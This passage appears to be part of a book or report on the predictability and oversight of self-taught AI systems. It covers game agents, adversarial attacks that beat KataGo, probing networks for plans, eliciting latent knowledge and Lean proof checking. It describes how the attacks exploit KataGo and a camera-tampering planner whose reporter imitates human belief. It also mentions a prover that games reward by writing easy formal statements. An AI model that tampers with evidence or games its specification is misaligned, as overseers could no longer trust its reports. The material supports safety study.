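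This argument doesn't establish how many moves she will get wrong. Many moves are obvious, such as recapturing a piece, and a beginner can often predict those even when a champion is playing.

Training on human examples makes a system's less obvious actions easier to predict. If a system imitates people, an observer can use her lifetime of experience with people to judge what a person would do. If it learned only from reward, she has to work out which action would earn the most reward, and the system may be better at that than she is.

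### How often self-taught programs choose human moves

Researchers can measure how humanlike a program's play is by giving it positions from human games and counting how often it prefers the move the human player made. This also measures how well an observer could predict the program by assuming it plays like a person, because an observer who expects the human's move will be right whenever the program picks it.

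In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues measured how often networks picked the move a professional had played. A network trained only to imitate human players did so in 54.3% of positions, though AlphaGo Zero was playing better than this network within a day of training. A self-taught network of the same size picked the professional's move in 49.0% of positions, and a larger self-taught network trained for 40 days did so in 51.3%.

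The self-taught networks were better at predicting who would win. The smaller one had an average squared error of 0.177 on the results of professional games, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network. A network that rated every game as even would score 0.25. (The paper's main text claims that the human-trained network predicted results better, but its table of errors shows the opposite.)

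Results in chess are similar. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, which uses AlphaZero's type of network but learns from human games. Each of its nine versions trained on 12 million online games between players of similar strength. The paper compared Maia with Stockfish and with Leela, an open-source program that learns by self-play as AlphaZero did, on nine sets of about 500,000 positions, one for each skill level. The table gives the range of best scores for five versions of each program.

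| Program | Source of its skill | Agreement with human moves |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | Human games | 50.8% to 52.9% |
| Leela | Self-play | 26.3% to 46.0% |
| Stockfish | Expert-written rules and search | 35.4% to 41.1% |

No program could predict close to 100% of human moves, because different people choose different moves in the same position. Training on human games may not explain the whole gap in accuracy between Maia and Leela, since Maia also picks its moves without tree search. Adding even a small search reduced Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. A later version, *Maia-2* (2024), covers all skill levels with one model and predicts human moves better than the original.

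Of the Leela versions in the table, the strongest agreed with people most often and the weakest least often. Early versions still played partly at random, while later ones had found many of the good moves that people also know. Greater skill therefore does not make every move stranger, although the argument about the chess player still holds because there are still some moves she cannot find.

Making a program weaker does not make it act more like a human either. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of the chess program Stockfish that searched to different depths. The strongest versions were the best at predicting human players' moves at almost every skill level, including the low ones. So developers can't assume that limiting a system's skill will make its actions familiar.

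Experience with one superhuman program also does little to help people predict another. The strongest versions of Leela and Stockfish chose the same move in only 47% of positions, while any two versions of Maia agreed in at least 65%.

An observer who predicts half of the moves correctly still has little idea of a longer plan. If each guess has an even chance of being right, independently of the others, she will predict ten moves in a row about once in 1,000 attempts. In practice, some sequences are easier to predict because the moves are forced, but others contain a surprise like AlphaGo's move 37.

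### Self-taught agents with human partners

A program that plays Go against people can win without predicting them well. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why with two small games. In the competitive game, a program that expects perfect play might choose an option that earns it 3 points if its opponent plays perfectly. If the opponent makes a mistake, the program earns 7, so the wrong prediction does no harm. In the cooperative game, the same expectation might lead the program to choose an option that earns 8 points if its partner plays perfectly but only 1, the worst possible score, if the partner makes a mistake.

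The team tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it. Both players receive 20 points for each soup. The test used five kitchen layouts, each with its own agents.

Carroll and colleagues compared three kinds of agent: one trained by self-play, one trained with a small group of other self-taught agents, and one trained with a network that imitated people. The team recorded about 16 games between human players on each layout. They used some of these games to build the imitating network and the rest to build a separate simulated person for testing the agents. For most layouts, the third agent also began its training with self-play.

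Sixty people recruited online then played all five layouts, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the model of people scored higher than both self-taught agents on three layouts, and about as well as the better of them on the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant after the team excluded 41 games in which people seemed not to cooperate. With those games included, its advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

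The self-play agents cooked well with copies of themselves, but had trouble with people because of *conventions*, habits that work because both partners share them, like driving on the left. An agent that practises with its own copies can settle on any habit, because the copy always has the same one. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top pot, and an agent would wait for soup from it while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents expected everyone to walk in one direction and kept colliding with people until the person gave way.

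Conventions for communicating can be even harder to guess. Carroll and colleagues cite agents trained together on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. The agents used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was ready to play, whereas a person would take them to be about a card's colour.

The gap between the agents was smaller with real people than with simulated ones, probably because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them. A player with time to practise can learn to predict even a strange habit, but a nurse who meets a new robot in a corridor has to guess at once which way it will turn.

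### Two ways to learn Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory but usually need each other's help to advance. In the "no-press" version they can't exchange messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. Conventions matter a great deal, because a move that one group reads as an offer of help might look like a threat to another.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned without human games. Tests of single agents against six copies of a program that plays more like people showed that self-play could easily lead away from strategies that work with human-like players. Stopping the training early made agents more effective against those players, as did using a fixed network, trained on human games, to propose the moves considered during self-play.

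Several sets of conventions can work well in Diplomacy if all the players follow the same one. Self-play rewards an agent for coordinating with copies of itself, so it can settle on conventions that no human group uses. More training makes the agent better at playing by those conventions but doesn't bring them closer to human ones.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, an agent that still learns through self-play but looks for moves that earn high reward without differing too much from a policy that imitates people. The KL penalty for language models involves the same kind of trade-off. The method also gives the agent a model of human play to respond to while it trains.

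Two versions of Diplodocus entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people, ranging from beginners to experts. Both had a higher average score than every other participant who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating. An agent can therefore stay fairly close to human play and still beat most people.

The experiments with DORA's training method measured play against human-like programs, while Diplodocus played against real people. Tournament scores also don't measure how well opponents anticipated an agent's moves. But the penalty in Diplodocus discourages moves that people rarely play, so someone who knows human Diplomacy should find Diplodocus easier to predict than an agent with its own conventions.

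### Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

Developers can also make an agent's conventions less rigid without human examples. Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to cook in many kitchens, because habits that suit a single layout would no longer help. Researchers have since tried this, and have also trained agents with more varied partners.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent that trained with partners chosen for their different habits. In the ring-shaped kitchen layout, it was the only agent whose average score with people exceeded 3.25, the score people achieved with an expert human partner. The result was barely significant (p = 0.045) and came from one layout. The convention that plain self-play produced worked well in only half of the situations where conventions mattered.

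More recent work also varies the surroundings. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied self-play partners with varied kitchens, much as Carroll and colleagues had proposed, and reports better coordination than earlier methods in tests that included games with 73 people. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that varied partners alone often fail to prepare an agent for strangers. Their method blocks off some of the game's states during training, which exposes the agent to many kinds of imperfect partner. They also report strong results with people.

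Another approach is to have agents coordinate around things that unfamiliar partners can also see. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents for attending to the same prominent objects as their partners, as two people might both look at a pot before one picks it up. This improved cooperation with unknown partners.

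These studies weaken the claim that an agent needs human examples to work with people, but they provide less evidence about partners who want something the reward leaves out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a human player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. Tomato soup takes more steps in this kitchen, so partners trained to maximise the score make only onion soup. An agent trained with a varied group of such partners spoiled the person's plan, because the partners differed in how they made onion soup but none had ever preferred tomatoes.

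### Failures that people would not make

An observer may also want to predict when a system will fail. People often predict each other's failures by judging overall skill. A professional Go player, for example, has almost certainly mastered what beginners learn, because she was once a beginner.

A self-taught program may learn things in a different order from people, so its advanced skills are less reliable evidence that it has learned the basics. In Go, a ladder is a sequence of captures that can run across the whole board, and it is one of the first things people learn. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only much later in its training.

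KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by self-play and is far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program specifically to beat it. This attacker could query KataGo's network for its response to a position, but had no access to the network's parameters. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that ran 4,096 simulations per move, more than enough to beat the best human players. Even when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

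The attacker loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by leading it to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to protect. For most of the game, KataGo's value network usually puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99%. This estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring, though a person would have seen the danger much earlier.

People can also exploit the weakness once they know about it. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

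KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that resembled the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the old design had caused the problem. Most of the figures below come from this paper, and one comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the researchers' organisation, FAR.AI.

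| Version of the program | Simulations per move | Games won by an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo without a defence, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Extra training positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra training positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Extra training positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

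The first two defences worked well against attacks that KataGo had already faced, and new attacks took more computation and were often less successful. But a newly trained attacker still beat each defence, usually with another version of the ring. The versions look much alike to a person and are about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo did not apply what it had learned from one version to the next. One attacker also found a new weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.

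Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only plays opponents that match its strength and choose moves the same way may never see the positions that would expose its mistakes. The vision transformer also lost, so the older network design was not the only cause, but its losses don't show whether the problem comes from self-play or from neural networks generally. Image classifiers and language models, which do learn from human data, also fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them. The Go results therefore don't show that human examples would have prevented the weakness.

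Average skill can be a poor measure of reliability. If a program blunders in one ordinary game out of 10,000, its average results will look almost perfect, yet an opponent who knows how to bring about that blunder can beat it nearly every time. An automated trading system could face a similar problem if another trader learned which market conditions confused it. Such conditions could also arise without an opponent if the market changed in a way that the system's training had not covered.

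### How far the game results apply

Results from games like chess probably understate how hard prediction will be elsewhere. Everyone knows that a chess program's goal is to win, and the rules determine whether it has won. Elsewhere, observers may be wrong about the goal. The CoinRun agent appeared to be pursuing the coin until researchers moved it, so even a prediction about results would have failed. An agent in the real world can also choose from many more actions than a chess program can.

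In other ways, games may make self-taught systems look less predictable than they need to be. AlphaZero got no reward for playing moves that people could follow. An agent that worked with people could get more reward by being easy to understand, as the cooking agents might have done if they had trained with human partners. But such an agent would learn about people, and not knowing about them might have made it easier to check.

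Researchers also disagree about whether Go is a hard or an easy test of reliability. Wang and colleagues say that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to build a reliable system, because an opponent has few legal moves and programs are much stronger than people. If Tseng and colleagues are right, systems with more freedom to act will be harder to protect.

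The attackers in these experiments also had the advantage of practising against a fixed program. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could instead keep updating itself as opponents look for weaknesses. Such a program might fix a fault after its first loss, but every update could also change behaviour that people had learned to expect.

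## Reading what a self-taught network has learned

People watched KataGo play for years without noticing that it often failed to protect a large ring of stones. Inspectors who could read its network directly might have found this weakness before an opponent did. They might also see a system's plan before it acts.

How much of a network an inspector could understand depends on the concepts the network uses. AlphaZero cannot explain its working in words, as a language model can, but it may still have formed human concepts such as king safety, because they help it win. It may also have formed useful concepts that no person has, and the inspector would have to learn these before she could recognise them.

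### Linear probes

When a chess position enters AlphaZero's network, it passes through 20 layers. Each layer produces 16,384 numbers, its *activations*, and none of them comes with a label. A *linear probe* is a simple model that tries to predict a human concept from the activations of one layer. It multiplies each activation z by a weight w, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

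Without changing the network, researchers choose the probe's weights to fit positions where they know the right answer, and then test the probe on other positions.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to positions from 100,000 human games. A program calculated the correct value of each concept, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8's formulas for king safety, threats and other features, and the researchers added 116 of their own.

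A probe that predicts a quantity perfectly scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8, because guessing would be right half the time.

The board already contains everything needed to work out whether a queen is in danger, so a high score does not mean that the network has added information. But a weighted sum is too simple to work out much on its own. If a probe succeeds on a trained layer and fails on both the raw board and an untrained network, training has made the concept easier to read. McGrath and colleagues made both comparisons, and also checked that their probes could not predict random labels.

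Even then, the network may not be using the concept. In a longer preprint with the same title, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) warn that a probe may detect something that accompanies the concept instead. For example, a probe for danger to the king might respond to the number of enemy pieces nearby. It would do well in most games but miss a threat from a single distant bishop. To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

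A low score is also hard to interpret. The network may encode the concept in a way that a weighted sum cannot capture. The team also penalised probes for using many activations, so a concept spread over the whole board could score low even if the network encodes it.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

AlphaZero's network formed many human chess concepts without human examples. Early in training, probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. By step 64,000 of a million, they scored above 0.75 from the tenth layer on. Probes could also detect whether a player was in check and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead.

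| Training steps | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| 10,000 to 30,000 | That material (the pieces each side has) matters |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | Standard openings |
| Around 32,000 | Many concepts became much easier to predict; king safety, threats and mobility began to count for more in its evaluations |
| 128,000 | Relative piece values close to those that people use |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, found a similar order by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training, before he had seen the other results. He thought the version from step 16,000 had only a crude understanding of material, and it lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. He thought the main improvement between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety.

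The probes did worst on concepts about pawns, such as how many stand on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The method may be at fault, because a board usually has more pawns than any other piece and the penalty made it harder for probes to track them all.

The results for threats and material are more concerning. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its activations predicted Stockfish's threat score better at first, then worse. After about 100,000 training steps, its later layers also became less informative about Stockfish's material score. AlphaZero may have moved beyond the human version of these concepts, or its later layers may have used the information and then discarded it. When McGrath and colleagues searched the activations for patterns without a list of human concepts, they could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers. Those layers are closest to the choice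 of move, so probes may detect the part of AlphaZero that resembles human chess and miss some of what makes it stronger than people.

In a second training run, the network learned concepts in a similar order, but networks from different runs did not always favour the same moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, many players consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two of four runs gave one of them, the Berlin defence, probabilities of 93% and 89%, while the other two gave it 6% and 8%. An inspector who knew which moves one network favoured could therefore be wrong about another, even if both were trained with the same program and method.

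### Finding concepts that people lack

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, instead used AlphaZero's choices to look for new concepts.

They started with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero's search favours one line of play and rejects others. The team recorded the activations along a chosen line and a rejected one, and looked for a list of weights v that gave the chosen line the higher score at every step t:

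v · z(chosen, t) ≥ v · z(rejected, t)

Suppose a layer had only three activations, which were (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) on the chosen line and (0.3, 0.2, 0.6) on the rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) would separate the lines, giving them scores of 0.9 and 0.3. These weights define a direction in the network's activity, which the team treated as a candidate concept. Many directions can separate a pair of lines, so the method selects the one whose weights have the smallest total size, and compares the chosen line with several rejected ones. If a plan works by avoiding something, the chosen line must score lower than the rejected ones instead of higher.

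A direction may fit only the position it came from, so the team tested whether each candidate was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. If the direction captured a general idea, this version should improve more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

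The next filter tested for novelty. The team extracted one set of basic patterns from the activations produced by AlphaZero's games and another from those produced by human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reconstructed it more accurately than the human ones did, no matter how many patterns the team used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters. But an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play could also pass the novelty filter.

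Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. After the first round, they studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
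|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. (The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 percentage points, which would fit a score of 7 of 16 rather than 7 of 15.) Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and four players are too few to support more than that. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one independent measurement, the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than it looks. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, or the grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated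 AlphaZero puzzles would have helped rule out these explanations, as a similar comparison did for the AI student.

One puzzle shows what learning one of these concepts involves. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the advanced pawn weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen and still have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first and two of four afterwards.

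Schut and colleagues could describe each of these plans but struggled to say exactly what the plans had in common. People may therefore learn to apply a machine's concept without being able to put it into words. That could be enough to improve someone's chess, but an inspector would need to describe a dangerous strategy in order to forbid it.

Language models might help put what a network has learned into words. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, scored explanations of chess moves by how well their ideas carried over to new positions. Leading language models did poorly when asked directly, often describing superficial features of the board. Having them look for properties present in one line of play but absent from another nearly tripled the average score. Such an explanation can identify what a good move achieves, but the chess program may have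 chosen the move for another reason.

### Plans inside game networks

AlphaZero's tree search plans explicitly, so inspectors can read the lines of play it considers. A network can also learn to plan internally, which leaves no list of moves to read. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for internal planning in Leela's policy network, which proposes moves without any tree search.

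"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tested Leela Chess Zero on tactical puzzles with a single best line of play. A simple probe of Leela's activations could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. When the activations on individual squares were changed, squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on Leela's current move. Leela was therefore using the information as well as storing it, which a probe alone could not have shown.

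Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) presents evidence that Leela's learned preferences can override its look-ahead. Leela may therefore find a good line and still play a different move, so reading the network's plan does not always reveal what it will do.

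Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found planning in an agent with no built-in search or model of its environment. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The team used probes to find concepts useful for planning and watched plans form in the network. When they altered the plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The agent's planning method resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from their targets. The plans emerged at the same stage of training as the ability to benefit from extra computing time.

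*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a similar Sokoban network extends a plan step by step. When the researchers adjusted the network's parameters so that plans could spread further without fading, it solved a level it had previously failed.

These results suggest that the weaker chess player, who cannot work out AlphaZero's best move herself, might be able to read it in the network. So far, though, researchers have read plans only in games, where they knew what a plan would look like. They could look in the fixed place that each square of the chessboard has in Leela's network, but there is no obvious place to look for a plan to discourage customers from complaining.

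### Whether capable systems arrive at similar concepts

Inspecting networks would be easier if capable ones tended to form the same concepts whatever they learned from. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as networks grow, their internal representations become more alike, even across different kinds of data, because they approach a shared statistical model of reality.

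One way to test whether two networks have learned similar representations is to give them the same set of images and list the ten that each network represents as most similar to a particular image. If the lists share six images, the overlap is 60%. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but reports no consensus on what the networks are converging towards.

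Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, reached a more limited conclusion. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains, they showed that larger models and comparisons across many layers can inflate similarity scores. After they corrected for chance, overall similarity no longer rose much with size, but the overlap between nearest neighbours still did. Larger networks therefore become more similar in which things they place closest together, but not in how far apart they place them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove the trend in overall similarity, and they consider it an open question whether that trend exists.

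Some of the similarity may have nothing to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. On one common measure of similarity, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained models only 0.612, so much of the resemblance could come from the models' shared design. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some measured agreement may be coincidental.

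The evidence for convergence comes mostly from networks that learned from human text and photographs, so these networks may be converging on the world or on what people choose to record about it. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to models that predict the results of actions, and calls this area largely unexplored. Such models are closer to MuZero.

AlphaZero is better evidence, because it formed human concepts without human data. But it plays the same game as people, with the same aim. An agent with a different aim may not need the concepts that matter to people. The agent rewarded for closing complaints has to predict whether a customer will write again, but it can do that without a concept of fair treatment.

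### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if a network represents something people want to know, getting a truthful answer out of it may be hard. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. A planner picks the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some actions would tamper with the cameras, so the footage would look fine whatever had happened. The model may represent the tampering internally, because the tampering affects the footage it has to predict.

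An obvious remedy is to train a *reporter*, a second model that reads the prediction model's activations and answers questions about them. People supply the correct answers in situations they understand. But two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* says what the prediction model represents as true, while a *human simulator* says what a person would believe after watching the footage, which in the report's main example shows a vault that protects a diamond.

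| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place and the camera works | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | Stolen | Safe |

If people can label only the first two situations correctly, training does not favor the translator. The CoinRun agent's training left the same kind of ambiguity.

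A linear probe is a very simple reporter and can fail in the same way. A probe trained to detect whether the diamond is safe might instead learn to detect whether the camera shows a diamond. McGrath and colleagues largely avoided this problem because a program could label every chess position correctly, including difficult ones, but no such program exists for most questions about the real world.

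Developers could try to make human simulation harder. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend on the prediction model's internal state, since a human simulator could otherwise ignore most of it. The counterexample is a reporter that uses this state as a source of random numbers. If the footage would leave a person 90% sure that the diamond was safe, the reporter could answer "safe" for nine in ten internal states and "stolen" for the rest. Its answers would vary with the state but wouldn't report what the state means.

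The centre's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, identifies the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This is hardest where the AI's concepts have no human counterpart. In the vault example, people know what "stolen" means, so the translator only has to find the matching part of the network. But suppose a self-taught system that designs chips predicts failures from a pattern in hundreds of measurements that no engineer has named. If an engineer asks whether a design is reliable, the translator needs a rule for which versions of that pattern count as reliable. Her labelled examples cover only designs she understands, so they don't determine the rule for unfamiliar ones.

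Translating also becomes more complicated as the two sets of concepts become less alike, while simulating the engineer's opinion may stay about as hard as before. If training favours simpler reporters, it would then favour the simulator. Engineers could look for another way to check the design, but they would still not know what the network represents about it.

In the abstract of a talk that Gerlach posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Christiano says that eliciting knowledge would go much of the way towards safe deployment even if it worked only in the easier cases, where there is little doubt about how to describe that knowledge to a person. AlphaZero's knowledge of material and check is close to this kind of case, but the concept behind its bishop's detour is not.

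A self-taught system may have an advantage over a language model because, if it has learned nothing about people, its network contains no model of human beliefs for a reporter to use. But the reporter is trained on people's answers, so it could still learn what they believe and where they are mistaken.

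## Checking answers that go beyond human knowledge

An engineer who can't tell what a chip-design system's network represents can still build a chip it designed and test it. She could find out in an hour whether the chip adds numbers correctly. Finding out whether it will last 20 years takes much longer, and whether it is worth its price is partly a matter of opinion.

### Four kinds of check

The table sorts claims by the best check available for them.

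| Check | Example of a claim | Use as a reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| Machine proof | A theorem in a formal language | As often as computers can run it |
| Cheap test | A program sorts lists correctly | As often as computers can run it, but only for the cases tested |
| Slow experiment | A drug prevents strokes | A limited number of times |
| Judgement only | A tax system is fair | Only through people's opinions, which the system can learn to influence |

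A computer that checks one proof a minute can score about 526,000 attempts in a year, while a year-long drug trial produces one score. Developers can run trials side by side, but each needs its own patients and doctors. A system that learns as AlphaZero did needs millions of scored attempts, so it will probably gain knowledge fastest where checks are automatic. A simulator can replace a slow experiment with a quick test, but the system also learns the simulator's mistakes.

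Uneven progress could mislead people about how far to trust a system. If it has proved hundreds of new theorems, its tax advice may seem credible too, even though nothing in its training tested that kind of advice.

Mathematicians usually check proofs by reading them, which is a form of judgement. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research problems set by specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after experts read them, the company thought at least five were probably right. The experts rejected another that OpenAI had been confident about.

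### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small part of it, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by a permitted rule. An author can leave a gap by writing the word "sorry", and Lean flags it. If a proof has no gaps or added axioms, and the kernel works correctly, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or whether any person can follow it.

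Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. A list of goals that remain to be proved takes the place of the board position, and the moves are *tactics*, which are commands such as "use induction on n". Lean applies each tactic and returns the new list of goals. AlphaProof's network estimates how much work is left instead of who will win, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

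Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest one. Its network had first trained on code, mathematical text and Lean proofs written by people, so it was not fully self-taught. Experts also translated the competition problems into Lean by hand.

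That translation matters because Lean checks only the formal statement, which may differ from what people meant. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. Lean will accept a proof that (a − b) + b does not always equal a, since (3 − 5) + 5 = 5. The proof is correct, but anyone who reads the statement as ordinary subtraction will draw a false conclusion.

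A missing word can have the same effect. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and it had no known proof when Hubert and colleagues published their work. If the formal version left out the requirement that the two numbers be prime, it could be proved in about one line.

A problem mistranslated into formal language can still be useful practice, because a valid proof of it is valid mathematics. The danger is that people may use the proof as a solution to the original problem. A system that writes its own formal statements and is rewarded for each one it proves can also earn more reward by making them too easy, which is a form of specification gaming.

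### When the formal proof differs from the written one

A Lean proof may also fail to confirm the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have thought the original argument was sound.

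The researchers found less obvious differences between the written paper and the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In September 2026, the company announced an AI-generated proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time, which means the solution breaks down at some point. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean theorem requires five and is therefore weaker. Another estimate, concerning pressure, differs in both its statement and its proof.

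Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The main result could therefore be correct, but a mathematician who used the paper's stronger estimate would be relying on something Lean had not checked.

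Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, in general, removing the ambiguity from mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Because this result is about all possible texts, it doesn't stop experts from checking one particular statement, which can be far less work than checking a whole proof. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten mathematical results, each with a formal proof, in a document that is 249 pages long according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reader who trusts Lean to check the proofs can concentrate on the definitions and final statements, but may not learn why the results are true.

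### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger collection of 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. An unreleased internal model produced them, using the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time per result, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. People need far longer to check a difficult proof, so automatic checking would save a lot of work.

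In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report that 42% of the results in the collection had a complete Lean proof. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI warned that results without one might contain problems, which it promised to correct quickly.

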